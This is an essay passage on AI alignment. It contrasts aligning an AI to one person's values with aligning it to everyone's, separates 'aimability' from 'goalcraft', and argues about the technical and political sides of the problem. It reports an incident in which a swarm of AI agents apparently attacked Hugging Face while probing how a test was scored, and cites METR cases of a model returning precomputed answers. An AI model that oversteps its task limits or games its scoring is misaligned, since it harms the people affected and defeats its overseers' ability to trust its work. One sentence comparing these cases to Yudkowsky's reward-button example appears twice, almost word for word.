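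Their argument assumes that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, and that the shared parts of human nature are too imprecise to identify them. People with more modest hopes need much less agreement. Almost any two humans could design a world in which both had a good life, and pursuing a random goal such as making paperclips would rule that world out. So one person's values could be much better than an unaligned AI's but still a poor substitute for everyone's.

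### Where the one-person problem stands

By October 2026, nobody had come close to a one-person solution, and developers were still having trouble with the much simpler problem of keeping an AI within the limits of its task. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test they were taking was scored. Yudkowsky's reward-button example was cruder, but it reflected a similar worry.

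METR, an organization that tests AI systems, described further cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, a model asked to write a faster program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and returned that instead. METR noted that such models can often explain why users wouldn't want this. Yudkowsky's example of the reward button was cruder but raised a similar worry.

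These two cases don't show how often such failures happen, and both come from tests, where a model has an unusually clear score to aim for. They do show that understanding what people want is not enough for step 1 of the argument, because the AI also has to act on it, and an AI that cheats on tests can't be trusted to act on Ana's extrapolated values indefinitely.

This is a reason for an engineer to work on the technical problem, but a weaker reason for everyone else to put off the political one. The people who could negotiate a treaty or write a law are mostly not the people who could repair a training method, so work on one problem takes little away from the other. There may also be more room for newcomers on the neglected side. *AI Alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* separates "aimability" (getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends) from "goalcraft" (working out goals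 that would lead to the best outcomes), and notes that almost all technical work on alignment is on aimability.

Engineers also cannot entirely separate the political part from the rest. An AI that has to stay within the limits of its task needs to know what they are, and when the task involves other people's computers or money, the law already sets many of them. The AI is then relying on earlier political decisions about what one person may do to another. Developers can use those decisions while their AIs do work that people already do. When an AI can do things that no law anticipated, somebody will have to set the limits before an engineer can train it to stay within them.
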